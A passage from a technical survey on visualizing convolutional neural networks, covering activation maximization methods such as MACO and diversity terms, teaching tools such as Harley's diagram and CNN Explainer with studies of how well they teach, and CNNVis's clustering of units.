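where η is the step size. They combined four such operations.

| Operation | What it does | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Shrinks every pixel value slightly | A few extreme pixels dominate the image |
| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours, every few steps | Fine patterns cover the image |
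| Clipping by size | Sets the faintest pixels to zero | Faint patterns fill areas that the main object doesn't need |
| Clipping by contribution | Sets pixels to zero if their value times their gradient is small | The same problem, but with pixels chosen by their estimated effect on the activation |

Yosinski et al. (2015) tried 300 random combinations of regularization settings and picked four that gave recognizable and complementary pictures. For the "gorilla" neuron, one combination shows fine detail, another coarse shapes, and another only the outlines of important regions. They recommend looking at all four pictures together, which is sensible because the differences between them come from the settings. They report that a viewer can nearly always guess from such a set which class an output neuron represents, but this was their own impression, and they had chosen the settings to make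 the pictures recognizable.

"Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization" introduced the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a program that displays the activations of every layer as the network processes live webcam video. For the last convolutional layer of a network much like AlexNet, it draws all 256 feature maps as small grey tiles. Selecting a tile shows an enlarged map, a deconvnet projection, nine synthetic images, and the nine training patches with the highest activations, along with their projections.

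The live display makes it easy to test a guess about a unit. All nine top patches for unit 151 showed human faces, but the unit also responded to a cat's face and to lions. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network had learned to detect them because they help with other classes. Yosinski and colleagues also noticed a difference in stability that still pictures of each unit would not have revealed. When no ImageNet object was in view, the class probabilities varied with the camera's noise, while the face detectors and much of the computation in the lower layers stayed stable.

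### Optimizing a generator's input

A much stronger restriction is to allow only images that a second network can produce. As Olah and colleagues recount, Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2016 with a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic image. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they searched for the z that maximizes the unit's activation, a(G(z)). Another of their 2016 methods kept the images natural with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to clean up corrupted images.

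Learned models of this kind give the most photorealistic synthetic images, but the realism may come from the generator. Suppose a generator for two-pixel images can produce only uniform grey, G(z) = (z, z). For the unit with w = (3, 4) and the squared-norm penalty with λ = 0.5, the best image is (3.5, 3.5). A unit with w = (4, 3) gets the same image, although without the generator its best image would have the opposite contrast. Real generators are far more flexible, but someone who sees a convincing dog still can't easily tell which details activate the unit and which only reflect the generator.

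### Optimizing waves and shaking the image

Olah and colleagues kept the pictures readable without a learned model by optimizing each picture's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, which look like soft stripes of various widths and directions, and the Fourier transform computes coefficients that give each wave's strength and the position of its peaks. Their program scales the coefficients so that coarse waves change more easily than fine ones.

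If a fine wave has a scale factor of 0.1, the same step size changes it only a hundredth as much as a wave with a factor of 1, because the program applies the factor both when it computes the gradient and when it turns the coefficients back into pixels. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient points the same way over many steps, so this method preserves edges better than blurring does. Olah and colleagues also separated the colour channels, which are correlated in natural images.

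The change of variables doesn't move the maxima, so the two-pixel unit with the ‖x‖² penalty still has its best image at (3, 4). But a real unit has many local maxima, and the new variables affect which one a run reaches. Olah and colleagues weren't sure whether their method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Longer runs kept improving the result, which suggests it only speeds up the search, but the method reduced fine noise even with all other regularizers switched off.

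"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) randomly transforms the image during optimization. Before each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that only works when it lines up exactly with the network's filters then stops raising the activation, while a recognizable feature such as a dog's ear still raises it after moving a few pixels. The paper's images took 2,560 steps.

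The resulting pictures cover every channel of Inception-V1. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the post announcing the article, describes how they progress through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Zeiler and Fergus had seen a similar progression in projections, and the agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two methods have different faults.

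### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

The Fourier method worked less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to generate images that maximize each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class scores in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). They found that the images had far more energy at high spatial frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They reported that adding more transformations did not help.

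MACO writes each wave coefficient as re^(iφ), where the magnitude r is the wave's strength and the phase φ is its position. It fixes every r at its average over a set of natural images and optimizes only the phases, which removes λ and halves the number of variables. MACO leaves the phases free because people in psychophysics experiments recognize objects mainly by phase. It needs only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

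A linear unit's activation is a sum over waves, and each wave contributes most when its phase matches that of the same wave in the filter. MACO therefore copies the filter's phases, but takes each wave's strength from the average photograph. For a linear unit that detects only fine stripes, it would produce a picture with a normal amount of smooth shading, even though the unit doesn't respond to shading. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature.

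They compared 500 class pictures per method on three networks, and MACO's were closer to natural images on every measure. Other classifiers also recognized them more often. For pictures made with a ResNet, VGG16 named the intended class for 90% of MACO's and 20% of the Fourier method's. A separate test on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, removed parts of each method:

| Method | Distance from photographs of the class | FID | Class score |
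|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO, magnitude constraint only | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

(FID measures how far a set of images is from a set of natural ones. Lower is better for both distances.)

The magnitude constraint alone does about as well as the Fourier method alone, slightly better on the first measure and slightly worse on FID. Most of MACO's advantage on this network therefore comes from how well the constraint works with cropping and noise. Full MACO produces more natural images, but its class score (last column) is less than half that of the constraint alone, so its image is no longer close to what activates the neuron most.

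Fel and colleagues tested whether synthetic images help people predict what activates a neuron. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which would activate an output neuron more. Participants who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw Fourier images, who did not differ significantly from participants who saw no synthetic images. This is better evidence of usefulness than a naturalness score, but it covers only output neurons, which represent classes that already have names.

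### Units with more than one preferred pattern

One unit viewed with the Deep Visualization Toolbox responded most strongly to dog faces, but also to the flowers on a blanket. None of the nine image patches that activated it most contained flowers, but its synthetic images partly showed them. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated things, as this one does, is called polysemantic.

A toy unit shows why a single picture can miss this. Let

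a(x) = max(u·x, v·x), with u = (4, 0) and v = (0, 3),

and use the ‖x‖² penalty with λ = 0.5. The gradient only involves whichever pattern is currently ahead, so the starting image decides the result:

| Starting image | u·x | v·x | Final image | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | 3 | (4, 0) | 16 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 6 | (0, 3) | 9 |

Each run finds one pattern without revealing the other. Repeating the optimization many times and keeping the result with the highest activation, as Erhan and colleagues did, would show (4, 0) whenever at least one run started on that side.

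Olah and colleagues therefore optimize several images at once and add a diversity term that rewards them for being different. For each image, they compute a Gram matrix G from the activations of one layer. Its entry for filters i and j is

G_ij = Σ_(x,y) activation_i(x, y) · activation_j(x, y),

which is large if the two filters are active in the same places. The matrix records which filters respond together but not where in the image they do so. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices of every pair of images:

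C = −Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) cos(G_a, G_b).

In the toy case, two copies of (4, 0) score 8 each after the penalty, or 16 together, while (4, 0) and (0, 3) score 8 + 4.5 = 12.5. If a diversity term penalizes the identical pair by over 3.5 more than the mixed pair, the pair that shows both patterns scores higher.

Generating diverse images for a single unit changed how Olah and colleagues interpreted some units. The ordinary synthetic image for one unit shows two eyes under a downward curve, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one curves upward, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly supported this interpretation, and they included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to various kinds of balls, which still belong to one category. The images for a third showed cats,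 foxes and cars, which have no common feature that is easy to name.

The diversity term rewards any difference between images, including differences that the unit ignores. Olah and colleagues saw it add unrelated details, such as eyes. They also note that it doesn't separate variants naturally, which would mean, for example, putting footballs in one image and golf balls in another.

If many units mix unrelated things, single units may be the wrong thing to visualize. Activation maximization also works for combinations of units, since a(x) can be any weighted sum of activations. For instance, maximizing the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit produced a black and white mosaic. Images for random combinations often looked meaningful too, but less often than images for single units. As of 2017, Olah and colleagues had almost no idea how to choose good combinations.

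### Recent uses

Newer work still uses both kinds of Fourier variables. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) changes a photograph to raise a unit's activation, which shows what the unit responds to in that image. On Inception-V1, MACO gave slightly noisier pictures with less contrast than the older Fourier method, probably because fixing the magnitudes to those of the starting photograph leaves too little freedom. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) optimizes the complete wave coefficients, much as Olah and colleagues did, and reports less noise and more natural pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as the first method to produce such pictures for large modern networks without a learned image model.

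TEXTER, a method from Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, makes the picture an intermediate step towards a written explanation. For a given photograph and prediction, it works as follows:

1. Use Integrated Gradients to find the six neurons that contribute most to the predicted class.
2. Use MACO to make one image that maximizes the sum of their activations.
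3. Translate the classifier's features for this image into those of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space.
4. Pick the closest matches from about 130 candidate descriptions.

For one photograph classified as "cat", an earlier method gave the explanation "cushions", which were prominent in the image, while TEXTER gave "whisker spots". Choosing neurons by their contribution to a decision avoids explaining it by whatever was most active. The descriptions deserve some caution because the language models that write the candidates know the predicted class, and "whisker spots" would sound plausible for almost any cat.

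Yamauchi and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic images preserve the features behind the original predictions. ResNet-50 scored 0.92 on their top-1 accuracy measure, but a vision transformer scored only 0.11. They then added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a layer's activations into a list of numbers, only a few of them above zero, and made images for entries in that list instead. The transformer's score rose to 0.99, while ResNet-50's fell to 0.83. They attribute the transformer's initial low score to entangled features, where single neurons don't correspond to separate factors in the decision. A sparse autoencoder is one way to choose the combinations that Olah and colleagues didn't know how to choose.

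### Causes, companions and extremes

The main argument for activation maximization is that it separates the features that activate a unit from those that merely occur alongside them. Suppose a unit has w = (3, 0), so it ignores the second pixel, but the two pixels are equally bright in every photograph. The exemplars then all have two bright pixels, and nobody could tell from them which pixel matters. The gradient for the second pixel is zero, so a run from a blank image with the ‖x‖² penalty ends at (3, 0), correctly showing that only the first pixel matters.

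A strong model of natural images can undo this advantage. With the generator that only draws even greys, the image for the same unit is (1.5, 1.5), and the accompanying pixel reappears. Olah and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum from adversarial noise to dataset examples. A moderate penalty seems the best compromise for finding causes, even though its pictures look stranger.

The main objection to the method is that it shows only extreme activations. A dataset contains inputs that activate a unit strongly, moderately and barely at all, while optimization usually yields one extremely positive example, plus a very negative one if researchers also minimize the activation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that synthetic images usually produce substantially larger activations than natural ones, and tests whether networks process the two along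 similar paths.

The image that maximizes a unit's activation can misrepresent what usually activates the unit. Suppose a polysemantic unit responds to two patterns, u and v, and most strongly to u. If photographs often contain v and hardly ever contain u, then v causes almost all of the unit's activity in normal use, but the image with the highest activation still shows u.

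## Harley's node-link diagram and CNN Explainer

Projections and synthetic images describe one unit at a time, so they don't show how a network's units work together on an ordinary input. A node-link diagram represents the network with a point for each number it computes and a line for each connection. Textbooks have long used such diagrams for small, fully connected networks. Harley (2015), in *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, drew one for a working CNN and let people watch the network respond to their own handwriting.

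Harley's program runs in a web browser. The user writes a digit on a drawing pad in the top left corner, and a trained network classifies it. The rest of the screen shows the network in three dimensions, with the pixels of the drawing at the bottom and the ten possible answers at the top. The colour and brightness of each node show its activation. The user can zoom in on a layer or move along the network to get a sense of its size.

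Harley made the diagram for students of machine learning. Two earlier teaching programs had some of its features. Neural Java let students draw digits for a network to classify but didn't show the network. ConvNetJS displayed a CNN's activations layer by layer, but not as a diagram, and users couldn't draw their own digits.

### Counting the links

The network has two convolutional layers with 6 and 16 filters, each followed by 2 by 2 max pooling, and then three fully connected layers. Harley trained it on MNIST digits and shifted, rotated and skewed copies of them, and it reached 99% accuracy. The paper describes the images as 28 by 28 pixels, but its count of 1,024 input nodes corresponds to a 32 by 32 grid. A 5 by 5 filter fits in 28 positions along a row of 32 pixels, so each feature map in the first layer has 28 by 28 nodes. The table shows the rest of the calculation, which assumes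 that the network adds no padding around the image and that every filter in the second convolutional layer works on all six maps from the layer below.

| Layer | Nodes | Links into each node | Links into the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | none | none |
| Convolution, 6 filters of 5 by 5 | 6 × 28 × 28 = 4,704 | 25 | 117,600 |
| Pooling | 6 × 14 × 14 = 1,176 | 4 | 4,704 |
| Convolution, 16 filters of 5 by 5 | 16 × 10 × 10 = 1,600 | 6 × 25 = 150 | 240,000 |
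| Pooling | 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Fully connected | 120 | 400 | 48,000 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 120 | 12,000 |
| Output | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The network has 9,134 nodes and 424,904 links, though it only reads digits. A screen can just about show the nodes, but not the links. If each of the 240,000 links into the second convolutional layer were a line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide, the lines would need 24 million pixels. A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about 2 million, so the lines would fill the space between the layers with solid colour.

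The usual way to avoid drawing every link is a block diagram, which replaces each layer with a box and all the links between two layers with an arrow. This is easy to read but leaves no nodes to inspect. CNNVis and Summit, two later tools, keep some of the detail by grouping neurons. Harley's diagram keeps every node and hides the links until the user moves the cursor over a node. The program then draws the links that lead into that node, coloured by weight. There are 25 for a node in the first convolutional layer and 150 for one in the second.

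Harley points out that the links in a CNN follow a regular pattern, so the user can infer the ones that aren't shown. This works very well in the first convolutional layer, where the 117,600 links carry only 150 different weights (six filters with 25 each) and each weight recurs at 784 positions. Someone who has seen the links into one node of a feature map therefore knows the links into all the others. Hiding links would be a serious loss in a diagram of a food web, where nobody can guess one species' links from another's.

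The argument is weaker for the fully connected layers. Their links follow an even simpler pattern, since every node connects to every node in the layer below, but all 61,000 weights are separate numbers. The user knows that a hidden link exists but has to hover over the nodes one by one to find out whether it is strong, weak or negative.

Clicking a node shows its inputs, its output and the calculation between them. For a node in a convolutional layer, the program also shows the image patch and the filter, which helps students see that a convolution is the same thing as a set of weighted links. The vertical-edge filter from the first section, for instance, would be a node with nine links, three of weight −1, three of weight 0 and three of weight 1.

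A node here is a single position in a feature map, so the 4,704 nodes of the first convolutional layer belong to only six units. Harley describes a node's activation as how closely the output of the layer below matches the node's learned "ideal input". The strengths of the node's links form an image of this input. As with AlexNet's filters, a student can read this image directly only in the first convolutional layer, because in the second it consists of 150 weights spread over six feature maps.

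### Turning a 1 into a 2

Suppose a student draws a vertical stroke. The drawing pad has more pixels than the network's input, so the program shrinks the drawing. The bottom layer of the diagram shows this coarser version, and at the top, the node for "1" lights up. The student then turns the 1 into a 2 by adding a line at the base, erasing part of the stem and curving the top. After every stroke, the program runs the network again and recolours the nodes. Harley describes how the "1" node gradually loses activation while the "2" node gains it, and says that watching the network respond to such slight changes is one of the best ways to learn from the diagram.

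Changing the drawing is a small experiment on the input, much like covering part of a photograph with a grey square. If the network's output changes, the student knows that the new strokes caused it. Drawing also avoids the square's artificial edges, though a shape halfway between a 1 and a 2 may still be unlike the digits in the training data.

It is much harder to see which nodes inside the network brought about the change. The new strokes alter the colours of nodes in every layer, but the colours show activations, not contributions to the score. Take two nodes in the layer just below the output:

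| Node | Activation for the 1 | Activation for the 2 | Weight into "2" | Change in the score for "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |

P changes colour far more than Q, but Q does more than twice as much to raise the score. A patient student could discover this by hovering over the "2" node and comparing the colours of its 100 links with those of the nodes they come from, but would have to do the multiplication themselves.

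This only works for the last layer. In earlier layers, a node affects the answer through several layers of weights and ReLUs, and hovering over it shows what feeds into it but not where its own activation goes. To see which nodes a neuron in the 120-node layer influences, the student would have to hover over each of the 100 nodes above it. Even then, the direct links wouldn't show the neuron's effect on the answer. Measuring that effect would require ablation, and Harley describes no control for ablating neurons.

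The diagram shows a unit's activations for the current drawing, but not what the unit responds to in general. It includes neither the images that activate the unit most strongly nor an image synthesized to activate it. A student who suspects that one of the six first-layer maps detects horizontal strokes can draw a few and check, much as users of the Deep Visualization Toolbox could with a webcam. It is much harder to know what to draw to test the 16 maps in the next convolutional layer. Facebook's ActiVis, which came later, also displays activations but compares them across many inputs.

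### A fast response and an unnecessary button

Harley compared the program's response times with three commonly used limits. A response within 0.1 seconds feels continuous, one within 1 second feels immediate, and after 10 seconds people tend to turn to something else.

On a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card, the diagram ran at 60 frames per second while the user moved around it. With a modern processor, it took an average of 36 milliseconds to process a change to the drawing, well within the first limit. The diagram also ran at 60 frames per second on an iPad 2 but took about 250 milliseconds to process a change, so the response was immediate but not continuous. These speeds matter for the experiment with the 1 and the 2 because a student has to see the effect of one stroke before making the next.

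The drawing pad originally had a "Go" button that sent the finished drawing to the network. In early tests, users didn't know what to do with the button and wondered why nothing happened after they drew a digit, so Harley removed it and made the program run the network after every stroke.

None of this shows that students learn more from the diagram than from a textbook. Harley acknowledged that a proper evaluation would be a randomized controlled trial with machine learning students, and left it to future work.

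### From the whole network to one multiplication

Five years later, Wang and colleagues argued that no existing teaching tool connected a CNN's structure to its arithmetic. Harley's diagram showed how the layers fit together, and other tools explained the arithmetic. They had interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had already studied CNNs. Many of the 19 named the layers' computations as the hardest part to learn. Fewer named the network's structure, though most wanted a visual tool to explain it.

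CNN Explainer also runs in a browser. It uses a small network similar to VGG-16 that sorts colour images of 64 by 64 pixels into ten classes: lifeboat, ladybug, bell pepper, pizza, school bus, koala, espresso, red panda, orange and sports car. The network classifies 70.8% of validation images correctly. That is much worse than Harley's digit classifier, but photographs are harder to classify than digits, and students can investigate the network's mistakes.

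The opening view, called the Overview, draws one square for each unit instead of one point for each activation. Each square shows the unit's whole feature map, with red and blue for values on either side of zero and white for zero. This reduces the number of links. The last pooling layer has ten feature maps of 13 by 13, so each output neuron receives 1,690 activations. A diagram in Harley's style would need 1,690 lines per output neuron, whereas the Overview needs ten, each representing 169 weights. The Overview too shows the lines only when the user hovers over a square.

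Clicking a unit in a convolutional layer opens the second view, which shows a step that textbook diagrams often skip. A unit in the first layer has a separate 3 by 3 grid of weights for each of the three colour channels. The program slides each grid over its channel, draws the three resulting intermediate maps, and shows how they combine into the unit's feature map. Suppose at one position the red channel gives 22, as in the edge example from the first section, the green channel gives −4 and the blue channel gives 3. With a bias of −5, the unit's value at that position is 22 − 4 + 3 − 5 = 16. One participant in the later study was confused by this view until he read the note beside it. He then explained correctly that the network runs the convolution on each input and adds up the results.

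Another click opens the third view, where the user moves the grid over the input and sees the numbers in each of the nine multiplications. Similar views cover ReLU, pooling and softmax. For an output neuron, the program also shows how the network unrolls the 13 by 13 maps into one row of numbers, and colours each connecting line by its weight. A user can start from the answer "espresso", pick one of the units that feed into it and follow the calculation down to individual weights, while the neighbouring layers stay visible in the background.

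CNN Explainer shows how a network uses its weights, but Wang and colleagues left out the training that produces them. One of the instructors doubted that visualizing gradients in the tool made sense, and training a network in the browser would have meant downloading many images and waiting a long time.

### A bell pepper, a ladybug and an espresso

Wang and colleagues watched 16 students use CNN Explainer, and some of what the students did shows how much people can learn from a complete display of activations.

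One student chose a photograph of a red bell pepper and correctly predicted that the red input channel would have high values. This was a good way to check his understanding of the display, but he could make the prediction only because the image format defines what an input channel represents. To predict the values of a learned unit in the fourth convolutional layer in the same way, a user would first have to find out what the unit responds to, and the program offers no exemplars or synthetic images to help with that.

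Another student searched the web for difficult images and uploaded a photograph of a pizza with bell peppers. The network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" 0.2. He suggested that a red dot in the picture might explain the ladybug prediction. The guess is reasonable, but the activations alone can't confirm it. He could have tested it by painting over the dot and uploading the photograph again.

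A third student uploaded a photograph of himself, which the network classified as espresso, and he traced the feature maps backwards to find out why. None of the ten classes is a person, so the top class had to be wrong whatever the feature maps showed. To learn why it was espresso in particular, he would have needed each unit's contribution to the espresso score. For a unit in the last layer, this is the sum of its 169 activations, each multiplied by its weight. CNN Explainer displays these activations and weights, but its opening view colours the maps by activation, and users naturally follow the activations. The student then asked how experts interpret CNNs.

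The colours also depend on which group of layers the colour scale covers, which the user can change. An activation of 2 has the strongest colour on a scale from −2 to 2 but looks pale on a scale from −10 to 10, so a unit may look faint only because its scale also covers a layer with much larger values.

Both programs show every activation for one input, and CNN Explainer also makes it easy to check how the network computed each one. This helps users understand how a convolution works, but finding out why the network classified the image as an espresso takes further tests, such as ablation. Wang and colleagues suggest a related teaching feature that would let users replace ReLU with a linear function and see how the predictions change.

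### What the students thought

The 16 students (seven doctoral, seven master's and two undergraduate) came from one large university. All of them wanted to learn about CNNs, and none had used the program before. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their knowledge of CNNs at 2.06 on average. Each session took place by video call and lasted about 50 minutes. The researchers gave a five-minute introduction to CNNs and a three-minute tutorial on the program. The student then explored it freely with a checklist of features while thinking aloud, and afterwards completed a questionnaire and an interview.

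The average rating was above 6 on a seven-point scale for every question except whether the program was easy to understand. Nine students said they liked how it moves between the overall structure and the arithmetic. The animations were the highest-rated feature.

During the observations, many students looked at the sliding grid as soon as it appeared, but they reported understanding convolution only after reading the notes or opening the view with the numbers. One said that convolution was not easy to understand from the animation alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the animation helps indirectly, by letting students check an idea they have already formed, and say that only a controlled experiment could settle this. If they are right, a high rating for a feature is a poor measure of how much it teaches.

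Students with less knowledge of CNNs also needed more help. One found that there was too much information at the start and didn't know where to click. Others understood what a layer computes but not why that is useful, and asked why a network needs ReLU or why max pooling keeps the largest value and not the smallest. The tutorial article below the diagram briefly addresses some of these questions, but a student can follow every calculation in a pooling layer without learning why networks use pooling.

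The study had no comparison group and no test of knowledge. The students may well have learned something, but some of it could have come from the five-minute introduction, and 50 minutes with a good textbook chapter might have worked equally well. *CNN 101* (2020), a paper on an earlier version of the program, had planned a stronger study that would have randomly assigned undergraduates new to deep learning to different tools and quizzed them before and after. The first preprint of *CNN Explainer* by Wang and colleagues again proposed a before-and-after quiz as future work, this time to compare the program with textbooks and lecture videos.

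### Usability scores and test scores

As of 2026, there seems to be no controlled study of how well people learn from Harley's diagram or CNN Explainer. More recent studies have compared how people rate such tools, or tested interactive figures on other machine learning topics.

In *NeuroViz*, Rawassizadeh and Sharma (2026) asked 31 graduate students to try seven visualization tools in random order, for 5 to 7 minutes each. The students rated each tool on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, where a score above 68 is above average. CNN Explainer scored 65.48, and NeuroViz, the researchers' own tool, scored 80.97. NeuroViz animates the training of small fully connected networks, so it doesn't teach convolution.

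Rawassizadeh and Sharma report that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but they corrected for multiple comparisons twice. They multiplied the p-value by six, giving 0.0098, and also divided the significance threshold by six, giving 0.0083. With a single correction, the difference is significant.

This study is still weak evidence of how well the tools teach. All 31 students had already taken courses on neural networks, whereas CNN Explainer is for beginners, and its three levels of detail are a disadvantage when people have only a few minutes to use it. When the students ranked five of the tools for the clarity of their explanations, CNN Explainer and NeuroViz tied. The students in the earlier study had most of an hour, a tutorial and one of the researchers on the call, which may help explain why they gave ratings above 6 out of 7.

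Rentea, Migut and Krijthe (2025), in *Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?*, ran a kind of experiment that has not yet been done on CNN diagrams. They randomly divided 40 first-year computer science students, none of whom had taken a machine learning course, into two groups of 20. Both groups read the same texts on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which networks learn, and principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes many variables with a few new ones that keep as much of the variation as possible. One group had interactive figures and the other had still images of the same figures.

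The students took the same test before and after reading. The researchers measured the gain as

g = (post − pre) / (1 − pre),

where pre and post are the shares of the marks earned in each test. A student who goes from 0.1 to 0.55 has a gain of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, half of what there was left to learn.

| Topic | Mean gain, interactive figures | Mean gain, still pictures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.003 |
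| Gradient descent | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The interactive figures made a large difference for PCA, about one standard deviation, but almost none for gradient descent, even though the interactive group had an extra figure that didn't work as a still picture. Motivation didn't differ significantly between the groups for either topic. With only 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects, and it measured only what the students knew right after reading.

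Rentea and colleagues suggest that interaction may help more with abstract topics, and that gradient descent was closer to the calculus the students already knew. They also admit that their PCA figures may simply have been better. They cite an earlier study of electrical engineering students, which found that more interactivity made no difference to two kinds of learning and harmed a third.

It isn't clear which side convolution would fall on. Its arithmetic is simpler than PCA's, and a still picture of a filter over a patch explains a single step quite well. But still pictures are bad at showing how thousands of these steps add up to an answer, which is what CNN Explainer was built to teach. A fair test would therefore need questions about both how the layers work together and how to compute one activation.

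## CNNVis and Summit: graphs that group thousands of neurons

Harley's diagram has room for every node because its network only classifies digits. A network that sorts photographs into many classes can have thousands of units and millions of links, so even one square per unit, as in CNN Explainer, takes too much space. CNNVis and Summit also draw the network as nodes joined by lines, but they use fewer nodes. CNNVis merges units that behave alike into one node, while Summit selects the few units that are most active on a class. Both must also define what a line between two nodes represents, and a path through the graph can explain an answer only if its lines represent some effect on that answer.

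### Grouping units by their class averages

In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) describe CNNVis, a program for people who design and train CNNs. They developed it over twelve months with six deep learning experts, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

CNNVis first reduces the number of layers on the screen. It splits the network at each pooling layer and shows one representative layer per group, which the user can expand. Then it clusters the units within each layer. For every unit n and class c, it averages the unit's activation over the N_c training images of that class:

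a_n(c) = (1/N_c) Σ_j a_n(s_j),

where s_j is the j-th image. With ten classes, each unit gets ten averages, and a standard clustering algorithm groups units whose averages are similar. Here are three units and three classes:

| Unit | Truck | Automobile | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 9 |

CNNVis groups units that have similar average activations for each class. Liu and colleagues assume that these units have similar roles, but a unit that responds to wheels might be grouped with one that responds to windscreens because both are active on trucks. The averages also hide how a unit's response varies within a class. A unit with an activation of 2 on every truck has the same average as one with an activation of 10 on a fifth of the trucks and 0 on the rest. Users can correct the clusters by hand, and one expert moved a colour detector out of a group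 that mostly detected stripes.

Each cluster appears as a rectangle with two views. One view shows an exemplar for every unit, with larger pictures for more important units. The user chooses whether importance means activation or contribution to the output. The other view is a table with a row for each unit and a column for each class, coloured by the averages. CNNVis reorders the rows to put similar units next to each other but keeps the columns in the same order for every cluster, so that users can compare clusters.

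### Bundling the links

If the links between two clusters have weights of 0.9, 0.7, −0.8 and −0.8, their average is 0, so showing only the average would hide four strong links. CNNVis therefore averages the positive and negative weights separately, which gives 0.8 and −0.8 here, and draws a green curve for the positive average and a red curve for the negative one.

CNNVis then looks for biclusters. A bicluster is a set of lower clusters and a set of upper clusters in which every lower cluster connects to every upper one with a weight close to the largest remaining. CNNVis draws a small rectangle between the layers and routes these links through it. If three lower clusters all connect to four upper clusters, seven lines replace twelve. CNNVis sets these bundled links aside and repeats the search until the largest remaining weight falls below a threshold. It hides weaker links unless the user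 asks for them. An earlier prototype bundled lines by their position on the screen, but the experts found this didn't help their analysis because it didn't group links with similar weights.

A line in CNNVis therefore stands for an average weight. The weights are the same for every image, so the line doesn't show whether the lower cluster was active on a particular one. (Users can also colour the lines by gradient or by how much the weights changed during training.)

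The TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, part of Google's software for building neural networks, also groups nodes and bundles lines, but its nodes are operations. *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes how the tool draws the computation that a program's code defines. A node may be a matrix multiplication or an addition, and a line is the array of numbers that passes from one operation to the next. The tool groups operations by the names programmers give them in the code and moves minor ones, such as constants, out of the main diagram. A convolutional layer appears as a convolution, an addition and a ReLU, however many filters it has. The links are certain because each records where data flow, but training doesn't change them, so they can't show what the network learned. Users told Wongsuphasawat and colleagues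 that the diagram helped them check whether their code had built the network they intended.

### Networks that were too deep, too wide or stuck

Liu and colleagues tested CNNVis with their experts on a CNN with ten convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. One expert compared it with variants of different depth and width:

| Network | Test error | What the expert saw |
|---|---|---|
| Ten convolutional layers | 11.33% | Each cluster in the top convolutional layer matched one class |
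| Seven layers | 11.94% | More clusters mixed classes, such as trucks and automobiles |
| Twenty layers | 14.77% | Several consecutive layers had almost only positive weights |
| Ten layers, four times as wide | 12.33% | Several units in the lower layers detected nearly the same thing |
| Ten layers, a quarter as wide | 17.39% | Some clusters in the last convolutional layer mixed classes |

The positive weights matter because of ReLU. A layer that follows a ReLU receives no negative numbers, so if its weights are positive, its sums are mostly positive and its own ReLU changes almost nothing. If the ReLUs between layers change nothing, those layers can do no more than a single layer. For example, doubling an input and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. The expert concluded that the deepest network had redundant layers.

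This explanation is sensible, but Liu and colleagues don't report testing it by replacing those layers with a single one. The expert also said that CNNVis helped him decide which layers of an overly wide network to narrow. The experiment only compares networks that are narrower in every layer, so it doesn't show whether he would have picked the right layers.

The best case study concerns a failed training run. Another expert had changed the network's output function and its measure of error, and training stalled at a low accuracy. He first coloured the lines by how much the weights were changing, and found that those below the top two layers hardly changed. When he coloured the lines by weight, he saw that most weights were negative. In the activation tables, he found whole clusters of units with zero activation on every class, and the share of such units grew towards the higher layers.

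From this he worked out that negative weights and non-negative inputs were producing negative sums, which ReLU turns into zeros. A unit that always outputs zero gets a gradient of zero, so its weights never change. He added batch normalization before each ReLU, which rescales a unit's values across a batch of images so that they centre on zero. For example, values of −3, −2 and −1 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the unit is active on at least one image and can learn again. The network then trained successfully and reached an error of 9.43%.

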